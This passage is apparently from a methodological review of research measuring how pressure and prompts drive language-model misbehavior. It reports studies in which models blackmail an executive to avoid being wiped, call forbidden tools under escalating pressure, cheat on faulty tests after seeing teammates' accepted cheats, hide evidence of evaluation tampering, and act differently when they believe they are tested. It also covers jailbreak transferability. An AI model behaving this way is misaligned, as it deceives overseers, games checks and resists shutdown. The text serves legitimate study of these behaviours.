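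Whether the misbehavior would achieve its purpose made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't closely calculating the consequences of their actions. But they note that their cues for this factor were fairly subtle, such as a notice that outgoing emails would be delayed, while goal conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs. The odds ratio for "threat" applies to the particular threats they wrote, so a ranking of factors partly reflects how forcefully the researchers expressed each one.

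The strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 factors explained together. The researchers aren't sure how to interpret this, and the result for goal conflict depends heavily on what counts as misbehavior. In one environment, a user asks the AI to send an urgent email opposing a computer hardware purchase, and failing to send it counts as misbehavior. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible caution. After the researchers removed this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. Most other effects barely changed.

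### Circular analysis

The first versions of these environments usually produced no misbehavior, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. Tuning a scenario this way and then attributing the result to one part of it is called circular analysis.

Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, each with a true misbehavior rate of 5%, and samples 20 outputs from each. There is a 79% chance that at least one version will produce three or more cases of misbehavior, a rate of 15% or higher. If the researcher keeps that version, deletes the threat and samples again, the rate will probably fall back toward 5%, and the threat will seem to have tripled the rate even if it had no effect.

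Sampling new outputs from the version with the threat would reveal this mistake, but not a subtler one. If a researcher has adjusted every detail of a text until it produces the behavior, almost any change may make the behavior less frequent. Deleting the threat would then lower the rate, but so might deleting a paragraph about the weather. One check would be to delete an irrelevant passage as long as the threat and see whether the rate falls as far.

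As a precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly chosen models and randomly chosen combinations of factors, aiming to raise the average rate over all combinations. They would therefore have been less likely to keep a revision that helped only when the model was under threat.

The protection isn't complete, because the researchers sampled the combinations they considered risky more often. In 89% of runs the prompt gave the model a goal, in 75% there was a goal conflict, and in 50% there was a threat to replace the model. A revision that worked especially well alongside a goal conflict was therefore more likely to be kept than one that worked well without it, which could exaggerate the effect of the conflict. The researchers acknowledge this bias but don't think it is a major problem. They are less confident that effects measured in environments designed to elicit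 misbehavior will hold in ordinary ones.

### Separating pressure from new evidence

A model should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees, because the user may have supplied new information. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats resisting pressure and responding to evidence as separate properties. A model that never changes its answer resists pressure but also ignores evidence. Counting only changed answers can't distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that responds to evidence.

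Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, vary the two influences independently. Each of their 36 scenarios has a target proposition, such as "The patient should receive antibiotics", and four versions:

| | No request for a conclusion | Someone asks for a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A cue without relevant information | E₀P₀ | E₀P₁ |
| Relevant new evidence | E₁P₀ | E₁P₁ |

The evidence and the request favor the same conclusion, which supports the proposition in half the scenarios and opposes it in the other half. The versions without a request still mention the person who would make it, so that merely mentioning this person doesn't count as pressure. The signed pressure response, S, averages the effect of the request with and without the evidence:

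S = ½ [τ(E₀P₁, E₀P₀) + τ(E₁P₁, E₁P₀)]

Here τ(a, b) is how far the answer moves toward the conclusion the request favors when version a replaces version b. Suppose the request raises the model's average probability for the proposition from 40% to 50% without the evidence, and from 70% to 74% with it. If the request supports the proposition, S is ½(10 + 4) = 7 points. If the request opposes the proposition, S is −7, because the probability moved away from the conclusion the request favors. The response to evidence uses the same formula with the request and the evidence swapped.

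The models also answered in two other formats: a choice between opposing, uncertain and supporting, and a recommendation on a five-level scale. These categories have an order but no fixed distance between them, so τ is the chance that an answer from version a is closer to the favored conclusion than an answer from version b, minus the chance of the reverse. It ranges from −1 to 1.

S can be near zero even when pressure changes the answers. If pressure moves the answer by 20 points toward the requested conclusion in half the scenarios and by 20 points away from it in the rest, S is 0. Guo and Cui therefore also report the average size of the change regardless of direction, which here is 20. But random variation in the outputs makes this average positive even if pressure has no effect. Llama 3.1 8B made the same choice in all three repeated runs under identical conditions only 48.6% of the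 time, so its answers would often seem to have moved under pressure when they had only varied by chance.

The main results, with 95% intervals, are below. Probabilities are in percentage points.

| Model and format | Response to evidence | Response to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, probability | 5.6 (−2.1 to 10.1) | 0.6 (−2.6 to 3.6) |
| Qwen3 8B, choice | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
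| Qwen3 8B, recommendation | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability | 0.6 (−7.8 to 9.0) | −8.6 (−13.8 to −3.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recommendation | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.08) |

The conclusion depends on the response format. Qwen responded more to evidence than to pressure when it made a choice, but the reverse was true when it made a recommendation. Llama's choices barely responded to pressure, but its probabilities shifted in the direction opposite to the pressure.

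Some values are near zero even though the recommendations moved. In both models' recommendations, the average response to evidence was positive when the evidence supported the proposition and negative when it opposed it. The formula reverses the sign when the evidence opposes the proposition, so new evidence tended to make the recommendation more favorable in both cases. The models may have been unsure which proposition the answer should refer to. In a smaller test with 12 scenarios, labeling each answer field with its proposition changed Gemma 3 12B's response to evidence about the opposite proposition from negative to clearly positive.

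The measured effect also depends on the baseline input. Guo and Cui compared two controls for Qwen, one in which the person encouraged the model to weigh the evidence and one in which the person gave no guidance. The pressure response in choices was −0.13 with the first control and 0.08 with the second. In recommendations, it was −0.04 with the first and 0.26 with the second. Encouraging the model to weigh the evidence also changes its answers, so subtracting that control's result from the pressured result hides some of the pressure's effect.

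The figures for the second control also imply that Qwen's response to evidence in recommendations was about 0.56, compared with −0.04 in the main experiment with the same scenarios. Sampling settings may explain this gap. Several differences between Qwen and Llama shrank when both used the same settings, and the difference in how their recommendations responded to evidence changed direction.

A signed measure can also make a remedy look better than it is. When Guo and Cui told Gemma to resist pressure, its signed response in probabilities fell by 9.0 points, but the average size of its movement in either direction rose by 6.7 points. Some of the apparent resistance was movement opposite to the request. A developer who wants stable answers would need both measures to notice this.

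### Pressure in twelve steps

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) increases pressure in steps, whereas the experiments described so far either apply a given pressure or leave it out. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and AI systems that copy or spread themselves. In each scenario, an AI agent has a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault.

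If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages that press it harder and harder to finish. There are six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, the agent's own survival, the prospect of more power, and weak oversight. The agent gets up to twelve turns before the first message and up to twelve after each one. A run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or gets through all twelve messages.

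The PropensityScore is the share of runs in which the agent ever called the forbidden tool, averaged over the four subject areas:

PropensityScore = ¼ Σ_d (runs in area d with a forbidden call) / (all runs in area d)

Averaged over 12 models, the score rose from 18.6% with no pressure messages to 46.9% with all twelve messages, an odds ratio of about 3.9. Confusion about the rules seems unlikely to explain the increase, because in over 99% of cases the models answered that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool.

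The two scores don't give the agent the same number of opportunities, however. A run without pressure covers one period of up to 12 turns, while a full run covers 13 such periods, and the safe tool keeps failing throughout. This is the same problem as comparing one attempt with many. If the chance of a forbidden call in each period stayed at the rate measured without pressure, the score after 13 periods could reach 1 − (1 − p)¹³. It would be lower if some scenarios were riskier than others, so this figure is a ceiling for what repetition alone could produce:

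| Model | No pressure | All twelve messages | Ceiling for repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

Only one of the 12 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, exceeded its ceiling. The messages may well have pushed the others too, but we can't tell from the two scores. A better baseline would be a run with twelve neutral messages, such as requests to continue, in which the safe tool failed just as often.

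Sehwag and colleagues point out that many forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, including over 90% of GPT-4o's. This fits with the messages having caused the calls. However, GPT-4o often gave up on the task partway through and couldn't act again until the next message, so a neutral message might have had the same effect.

The benchmark also tests the effect of a tool's name. This comparison is cleaner because both versions have the same messages and number of turns. For example, the researchers replaced a name that mentioned forcing privilege escalation with one about enabling direct access to logs, but kept the tool's function and the warning about its consequences the same. The average score rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, an odds ratio of about 2.0. For o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, an odds ratio of about 7.8. A researcher's estimate of how much o4-mini misbehaves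 under pressure would therefore depend heavily on which name they chose.

### Whether the levels form a scale

The order of Sehwag and colleagues' pressure levels is reasonable on its face. Each kind of pressure has five components, and the researchers defined a series of intensities for each component. For time pressure, the deadline ranges from more than six months away to less than an hour. Later messages combine higher intensities and come from more senior sources, starting with automated notifications and ending with executives or board members.

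The benchmark's cumulative curves can't show whether the order of the messages matches their effect on a model. An agent that has called the forbidden tool stays in the count, so the curve would never fall, even if the researchers sent the messages in reverse.

The later levels also don't measure the effect of a single message. An agent that reaches level 8 has already read seven messages and seen the safe tool fail repeatedly. The runs that get this far are also not typical, because their agents have resisted everything so far. If few agents give in at level 8, the message may be weak, or the agents most likely to give in may already have done so. The benchmark's resilience measure has a related weakness. It is the average level at which failing runs fail, so it leaves out the runs that never fail.

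Researchers could avoid these problems by assigning each run a single level at random. They could then fit a separate coefficient for each level, as Järviniemi and colleagues did for the five versions of their instruction about misaligned behavior. If the log-odds rose from each level to the next, the levels would form an ordered scale. Researchers would also need to show that the steps are similar in size before treating a move from 2 to 4 as equal to a move from 8 to 10. Even then, level 5 of time pressure might not be as strong as level 5 of financial pressure. For now, the level numbers are best read as labels for a sequence of messages.

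### Twelve wordings of the same pressure

Any scale of pressure also has to cope with differences in wording. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, then had a user insist on a particular wrong answer. They measured how often the model explicitly adopted it. Two people each wrote six versions of the user's message before seeing any results, and the researchers compared these twelve with a standard version. The differences below are in percentage points:

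| Model | Questions | Average difference from the standard wording | Standard deviation across wordings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 | 10.1 | −22.2 to +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 | 8.1 | −35.1 to −8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 23 | −29.0 | 13.0 | −43.5 to −4.3 |

The standard deviations suggest that wording matters a great deal, but they are partly noise because there were so few questions. If each answer were as unpredictable as a coin toss, twelve equally strong wordings would still have a standard deviation of about 8 points with 36 or 37 questions, and about 10 points with 23. Real answers are probably more predictable, but chance could in principle explain all the spread for Llama and much of it for the other two models.

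All twelve new wordings were weaker than the standard one on Llama and DeepSeek, which makes this gap harder to dismiss. Testing only the standard wording would have led to an overestimate of how easily these models give in to this kind of disagreement in general.

If wordings differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the result from one randomly chosen wording can be 20 points away from the average over all wordings. Sampling more outputs from that wording won't reduce this error, for the same reason that more outputs can't replace more prompts. Averaging over twelve wordings would reduce the standard error from wording to about 3 points. PropensityBench handles this well because each scenario has its own messages, so its averages cover tens of thousands of wordings.

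Spreading pressure over several messages can also change its effect. Dutta and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 4B the same set of cues either across several messages or all together in the last one. Spreading them out raised the rate of false answers by 27.3 points. The differences for Llama and DeepSeek were 9.5 points and −1.2 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A benchmark that sends its messages one by one may therefore measure the effect of spreading them out as well as the effect of their content.

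Järviniemi and colleagues found that minor changes, such as rephrasing the user's instructions, made practically no difference to misbehavior, while details relevant to the task had large effects. Experimenters may need to vary the wording of the pressure more than the wording of the task around it.

### Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted

Other AI agents can also put pressure on a model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and Vaid counted how many agents did so.

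In one experiment, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the latest code from six neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The odds ratio is

(0.44 / 0.56) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 38.5

The odds ratio could be anywhere from about 31 to 52, because the reported 2% could have been rounded from anything between 1.5% and 2.5%.

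More importantly, this comparison was not randomized. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, but after that the agents' own behavior determined who had a cheating neighbor. An agent that starts to cheat may lead its neighbors to cheat and then keep cheating, so some of the association may reflect the agent's influence on its neighbors. Timing could also contribute, because cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and agents in later rounds had also seen more honest code fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised the cheating rate from 0% to 14%, even though the agents saw no cheating. On a second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the 38.5 may not generalize to other problems.

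In most of the other comparisons, the experimenter decided what each agent saw. Since agents in a comparison ran on the same model, they had no prior differences that could explain the result, and these comparisons can support causal conclusions much as a randomized trial can. The odds ratios below follow from the reported rates and counts:

| Change to the input | Cheating before | Cheating after | Odds ratio |
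|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one accepted cheat to the team's record, GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 31 |
| The same, GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 62 |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 6.7 |
| Adding a sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no cheat in view | 4 of 68 | 30 of 68 | 13 |
| Adding a line that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% | 0.09 |
| Adding a warning from an honest agent | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 | 0.15 |

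Vaid reports a pooled odds ratio of 119 (95% interval 72 to 197) over ten comparisons for seeing an accepted cheat. The comparison agents either worked alone or had an empty record, and which group is used can greatly change the odds ratio. In another experiment, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone. Against that rate, the 96% in the table would give an odds ratio of about 320 instead of 31. Most of the difference probably comes from the sentence about acceptance, which raises cheating before any agent has seen a cheat. The pooled figure also covers models that responded very differently, including Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated.

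A teammate's accepted cheat gives an agent working code and also signals that the system permits cheating. Vaid separated these two effects by showing agents the same cheat and changing only its recorded status. The odds of copying it were 22 times as high when it was marked as accepted as when it was marked as rejected, marked as accepted but later reversed by an audit, or left without a verdict. The code matters too, since an anonymous snippet containing a working cheat raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. And when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. Agents also copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84).

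The number of accepted cheats is a more natural scale than PropensityBench's levels because anyone can count cheats, but equal steps on it don't have equal effects. For GPT-4.1, the first accepted cheat added about 4.1 to the log-odds of cheating, while going from one to three added only about 0.9. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 1.9 and 0.4. An experiment that compared only one cheat with three would have found a modest effect and missed the much larger effect of the first cheat.

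## Resampling from partway through a response

Experiments on the whole prompt can show that an input made a behavior more likely, but not where in the response it had that effect. Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Researchers can stop the model partway through this text, sample many continuations from that point, and estimate how likely the behavior has become.

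### With and without one sentence

To measure the influence of one sentence in a model's reasoning, researchers keep everything before it and sample perhaps 100 continuations. They then add the sentence and sample another 100. The earlier text is identical in both groups, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the added sentence.

For example, suppose a coding agent can't get a test to pass, and its reasoning includes the sentence "The test only checks one value, so I could just return it." The counts below are invented:

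| Continuations sampled | Number | Cheated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From just before the sentence | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Of these, next sentence has the same idea | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Of these, next sentence has a different idea | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| From just after the sentence | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The sentence raises the rate from 30% to 60%, an odds ratio of 3.5. But in 40 of the first 100 continuations, the model wrote much the same thing anyway. The rate in the other 60 was 10%, and an increase from 10% to 60% is an odds ratio of 13.5.

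Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, base their measure of counterfactual importance on this second comparison:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the outcome when the reasoning includes Sᵢ, A′ is the outcome when the model writes another sentence Tᵢ in its place, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the persuasion score also uses. In the example it is 0.55 nats, or 0.18 nats if we count all 100 of the first continuations. Like the persuasion score, it measures how much the outcomes change but not in which direction.

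For a behavior that is either present or absent, a signed difference is easier to interpret. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by much of the same team, define the effect of a group C of similar sentences as

Effect(C) = average over Sᵢ in C of [p(behavior | S₁…Sᵢ) − p(behavior | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁)]

In the example, this difference is 30 percentage points. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses the same kind of difference and calls it the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning.

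Macar and colleagues applied the formula to a small model, Qwen3 8B, that was deciding whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. For one resume, the sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview by 4.9 percentage points, apparently because it distinguished offering an interview from making the final hiring decision.

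### When the outcome is settled

An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues compared this with resampling on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard math problems. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, which proposed converting the number to decimal first. Under resampling, the chance of the correct answer, 19, jumps at that sentence. Forced answers miss the jump because the model has not yet done the calculation. Across the ten problems, forced answers gave the most importance to calculations, while resampling gave more importance to sentences that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step.

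A model can also become more or less likely to show a behavior before its reasoning mentions that behavior. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a 2026 follow-up, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied a number-guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading the answer from a file. The model often considered cheating only late in its initial reasoning, typically 88% of the way through. But when the researchers resampled from much earlier points, the model cheated at a high rate wherever they cut one trace (a complete piece of reasoning), while for another trace the rate fell to nearly zero by the thirtieth paragraph. The model was more likely to cheat when it spent the first ten paragraphs of a trace discussing the set-up rather than the guessing problem itself.

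### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, since the model may express it again later. To measure this, Macar and colleagues resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and resample again. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until the idea no longer reappears. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, compares outcomes with the sentence to outcomes in continuations where its idea never reappears.

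They applied both measures to a test scenario designed by Anthropic researchers, in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing within one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If the blackmail rate is near 50%, a score of 0.003 corresponds to a change of about 4 percentage points. Adding self-preservation sentences to the reasoning also made almost no difference. Sentences that planned the blackmail had higher importance scores.

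Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are mostly rationalizations, but they don't consider this definitive. The scores are surprisingly low, since chance alone would give an average of about 0.01 if the true rate were 50% both with and without a sentence and each group had 100 continuations. Unless the researchers pooled or smoothed their counts, the blackmail must often have been nearly certain, or nearly ruled out, by the time these sentences appeared. The higher score for plans is partly a result of the method, because a continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat.

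The result also doesn't rule out an effect from the threat of being wiped. The threat is in the prompt for every continuation, so it could push the model strongly whether or not the reasoning mentions survival.

### Text the model wrote and text someone inserted

Researchers have often tested the influence of reasoning by inserting a sentence they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues call this an off-policy intervention, because the model would probably not have written that sentence at that point. In an on-policy intervention, they instead sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those with the desired meaning, such as doubt about the plan.

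In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, inserted sentences had effects clustered near zero. This was true whether the researchers wrote them, took them from another model, or took them from the same model's reasoning elsewhere. Sentences that the model produced at that point had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behavior entirely. The researchers also checked how often the text immediately afterward simply ignored the new sentence:

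| Source of the new sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| The same model, elsewhere | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |

Math was an exception because the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and its own most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that correcting a calculation depends less on context than changing strategy does.

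Models may also react differently to text they would not have written. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term prefill resistance for a model's tendency to drift back to its usual behavior after someone else's text. A model may do this without being able to report that the text is foreign. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models were only slightly able to detect edits to their reasoning, whereas *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds an internal signal that distinguishes a model's own text from inserted text.

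A simpler explanation is that the model's own sentences are more specific. For example, Macar and colleagues sampled "However, that's speculative", which refers to the idea just before it, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Either way, a weak response to an inserted sentence is poor evidence that the same thought would have little influence if the model generated it itself. But the on-policy method can only test thoughts that the model sometimes expresses at that point.

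### Hints the model never mentions

An input can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the model's chance of giving the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

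Macar and colleagues then moved the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time. They transplanted the first sentence and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. Since this prompt has no hint, any increase in the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text. The rate usually rose gradually over the whole trace instead of jumping at one sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was also 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, so someone checking the trace for a single dishonest sentence might find none.

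The selection of traces probably exaggerates the rise. All 40 ended in the hinted answer, and any trace will lead toward its final answer by the last few sentences, with or without a hint. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. Even so, the gradual shape of the rise is evidence against the hint having its whole effect at one point.

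The reverse experiment keeps the reasoning and changes the prompt. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and resampled them with different material in the prompt. The model was more likely to finish its reasoning, and used fewer words associated with checking its work, when the prompt included extra text or earlier conversation turns. So the prompt still influenced the model at the end of its reasoning, not only through what the model had already written.

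### How much of an effect passes through the text

Changing the prompt and also resampling gives a rough idea of how much of an input's effect depends on particular thoughts. Singh and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 in a scenario where it finds a note, apparently from an earlier instance of itself, admitting to tampering with an evaluation. When later asked whether anything was suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The rate was 7.4% when the note came from a human employee instead. When the researchers restored the original note but resampled every sentence that relied on who had written it, the rate was 33.0%.

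Removing those sentences reproduced about a third of the prompt's effect in percentage points, or a quarter in log-odds. The rest of the effect may have acted through sentences the automated filter missed, or may not have depended on the written reasoning at all. The two notes could also differ in other ways that affect the model's behavior, so these fractions are approximate.

Macar and colleagues estimated a larger share for the job candidates. On average, differences in which kinds of sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between a typically Black female name and a typically White male one. They calculated this figure with a regression rather than resampling, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight resumes.

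Deleting every mention of an influence can leave much of its effect in place. In a small 2026 study, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) used a model trained to add type hints to Python code when it believed it was being tested. The model added them about 70% of the time when told it was under evaluation and 12% when told it was in deployment. The researchers resampled reasoning that mentioned evaluation until the mention was gone, and type hints still appeared about half the time. With no reasoning, they appeared only about 25% of the time, so the remaining reasoning probably still carried some of the influence. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, removed all detected mentions from similar models' reasoning. The gap in behavior between evaluation and deployment was then 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another,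 so the remaining effect seems to vary greatly.

### Samples, matching and hidden reasoning

The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences. Sampling 100 continuations at every sentence would take 14,400 continuations for one average-length trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes resampling for requiring so many continuations and proposes a way to trace links between parts of the reasoning without it.

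Even that many samples leave considerable noise. The difference in rates between two groups of 100 has a binomial standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Singh and colleagues used groups of 50, which raises the standard error to up to 10 points, and the highest-scoring sentence in their deceptive trace had an effect of 20.7 points. If the rate were near 50% and the scores were independent, a trace of 50 sentences with no effect would still have a top score at least that high about 60% of the time. The sentence may well matter, but resampling whole groups of similar sentences gives stronger evidence. For the job candidates, Macar and colleagues spread their samples across more traces, generating 500 for each version of a resume, sampling one continuation from each sentence, and averaging over similar sentences.

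The results also depend on how researchers decide that two sentences mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues convert each sentence into a list of numbers, compare the lists, and count a pair as different if its similarity is below the median for their data. This cut-off puts half the pairs on each side, whatever the sentences mean. A stricter definition of "the same" would leave more repeats in the comparison group and lower the measured importance. Singh and colleagues instead used a language model to identify the sentences to remove, but the model can also make mistakes.

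For many closed models, companies show users at most a summary of the reasoning, so outside researchers can't restart the model from a chosen sentence of the reasoning itself. They can still resample an agent from a point between its visible actions, such as opening a file or running a command, but they can't separate an action's effect from the effect of the hidden reasoning behind it.

With open models, researchers can read and edit the reasoning, but it may not reflect the computation that produces the behavior. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted single steps in three models' reasoning and had the models continue. The models tended to ignore the corrupted step on tasks that were easy for them and follow it on hard tasks. A sentence may therefore have little effect because the model didn't need written reasoning for that decision. Large effects can mislead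 too. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that cutting a model's reasoning short changed many of its decisions, partly by disrupting the format. Replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler showed that the content itself had a modest influence.

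## Whether pressure carries over from one model to another

Much of the evidence so far comes from small open-weight models, because researchers can read these models' logits and restart their reasoning from any sentence. Most people use larger, closed models, which companies replace often, so a measurement is far more useful if it also holds for a model nobody has tested yet.

Pressure can carry over from one model to another in direction, order or size. The direction carries over if an input that makes a behavior more likely on one model also makes it more likely on the other. The order carries over if the inputs that push hardest on one model also push hardest on the other. The size carries over if the push is equally large on both. When several inputs share a baseline, equal sizes in log-odds guarantee the same order, but the order can also match when the sizes differ. An input can push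 two models in the same direction but have a large effect on one and a negligible effect on the other.

### One strength for every prompt

The simplest account of transfer gives each prompt a single strength and each model a single resistance:

log-odds of the behavior = strength − resistance

Exam designers use the same kind of equation, with a student's ability and a question's difficulty in place of strength and resistance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, adapts their approach to red teaming by treating each attack as an exam question, which a model answers correctly by resisting.

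Suppose two prompts have strengths 2 and 3, and three models have resistances 1, 4 and 6:

| Resistance | Rate at strength 2 | Rate at strength 3 | Difference | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 15 points | 1 |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 1 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 3 points | 1 |

If the weaker prompt is the baseline input, the resistance cancels out and the pressure is 3 − 2 = 1 on every model. The difference in percentage points is the same for the first two models only because their rates happen to be symmetric around 50%. Someone who tested only those two would expect a difference of 15 points on the third model, but the actual difference is 3 points.

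With a much higher resistance, a model could receive the same push without ever showing the behavior in a test.

If prompts had fixed strengths, testers could evaluate a new model with far fewer of them. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes a bank of adversarial prompts whose strengths testers have already estimated on a group of models. Testers could then estimate a new model's resistance from a few of these prompts and use the equation to predict its response to the rest.

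### When prompt and model interact

In practice, a prompt may work unusually well or badly on a particular model. Statisticians call this an interaction and add a term for it:

log-odds = strength − resistance + interaction

If the weaker prompt has an interaction of 0.4 with the model of resistance 4, its rate rises from 12% to 17%, and the pressure shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The stronger prompt's rate is still higher, at 27%. With an interaction of 1.5, the weaker prompt's rate rises to 38%, above the stronger prompt's, and the pressure is −0.5. An interaction therefore changes the size of the pressure, and also reverses its direction if it is larger than the gap in strength between the two prompts.

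The order of prompts can also change between models when each model has only one resistance, if some prompts separate models more sharply than others. Stanford AIMS Lab allows for this by giving each prompt a slope, which multiplies the difference between the prompt's strength and the model's resistance. For example, against a model with resistance 1, a prompt with strength 3 and slope 0.5 succeeds 73% of the time, while a prompt with strength 2 and slope 2 succeeds 88% of the time. Against a model with resistance 4, the first prompt succeeds 38% of the time and the second only 1.8%.

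Some apparent interactions between input and model come from the measurement. If a judge's error rates differ between models, the same push can look larger on one of them. Whether the real interactions are small enough to ignore has to be tested, and the answer seems to depend on how similar the models are.

### Jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied each of 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They then sampled ten responses to each input from every model, about two million in all. A language-model judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant)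 to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

An input's strength on the first model, the source, was the mean of its ten scores. On the second model, the target, an input succeeded if its highest score out of ten was at least 0.5. This makes success fairly easy, because an input that scores that high on only 7% of responses would still succeed about half the time. The mean is steadier, which matters because the scores varied a great deal. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

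Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through every model and recorded the internal activations at the last token. For each instruction, they found its 100 nearest neighbors, the other instructions with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbor relations they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbors for every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare. Because the instructions were harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

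The researchers tested the predictions using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target model had a higher strength on the source model than a randomly chosen input that failed on the target. They calculated it for all 380 ordered pairs of models, then averaged the two directions of each pair, which left 190 values.

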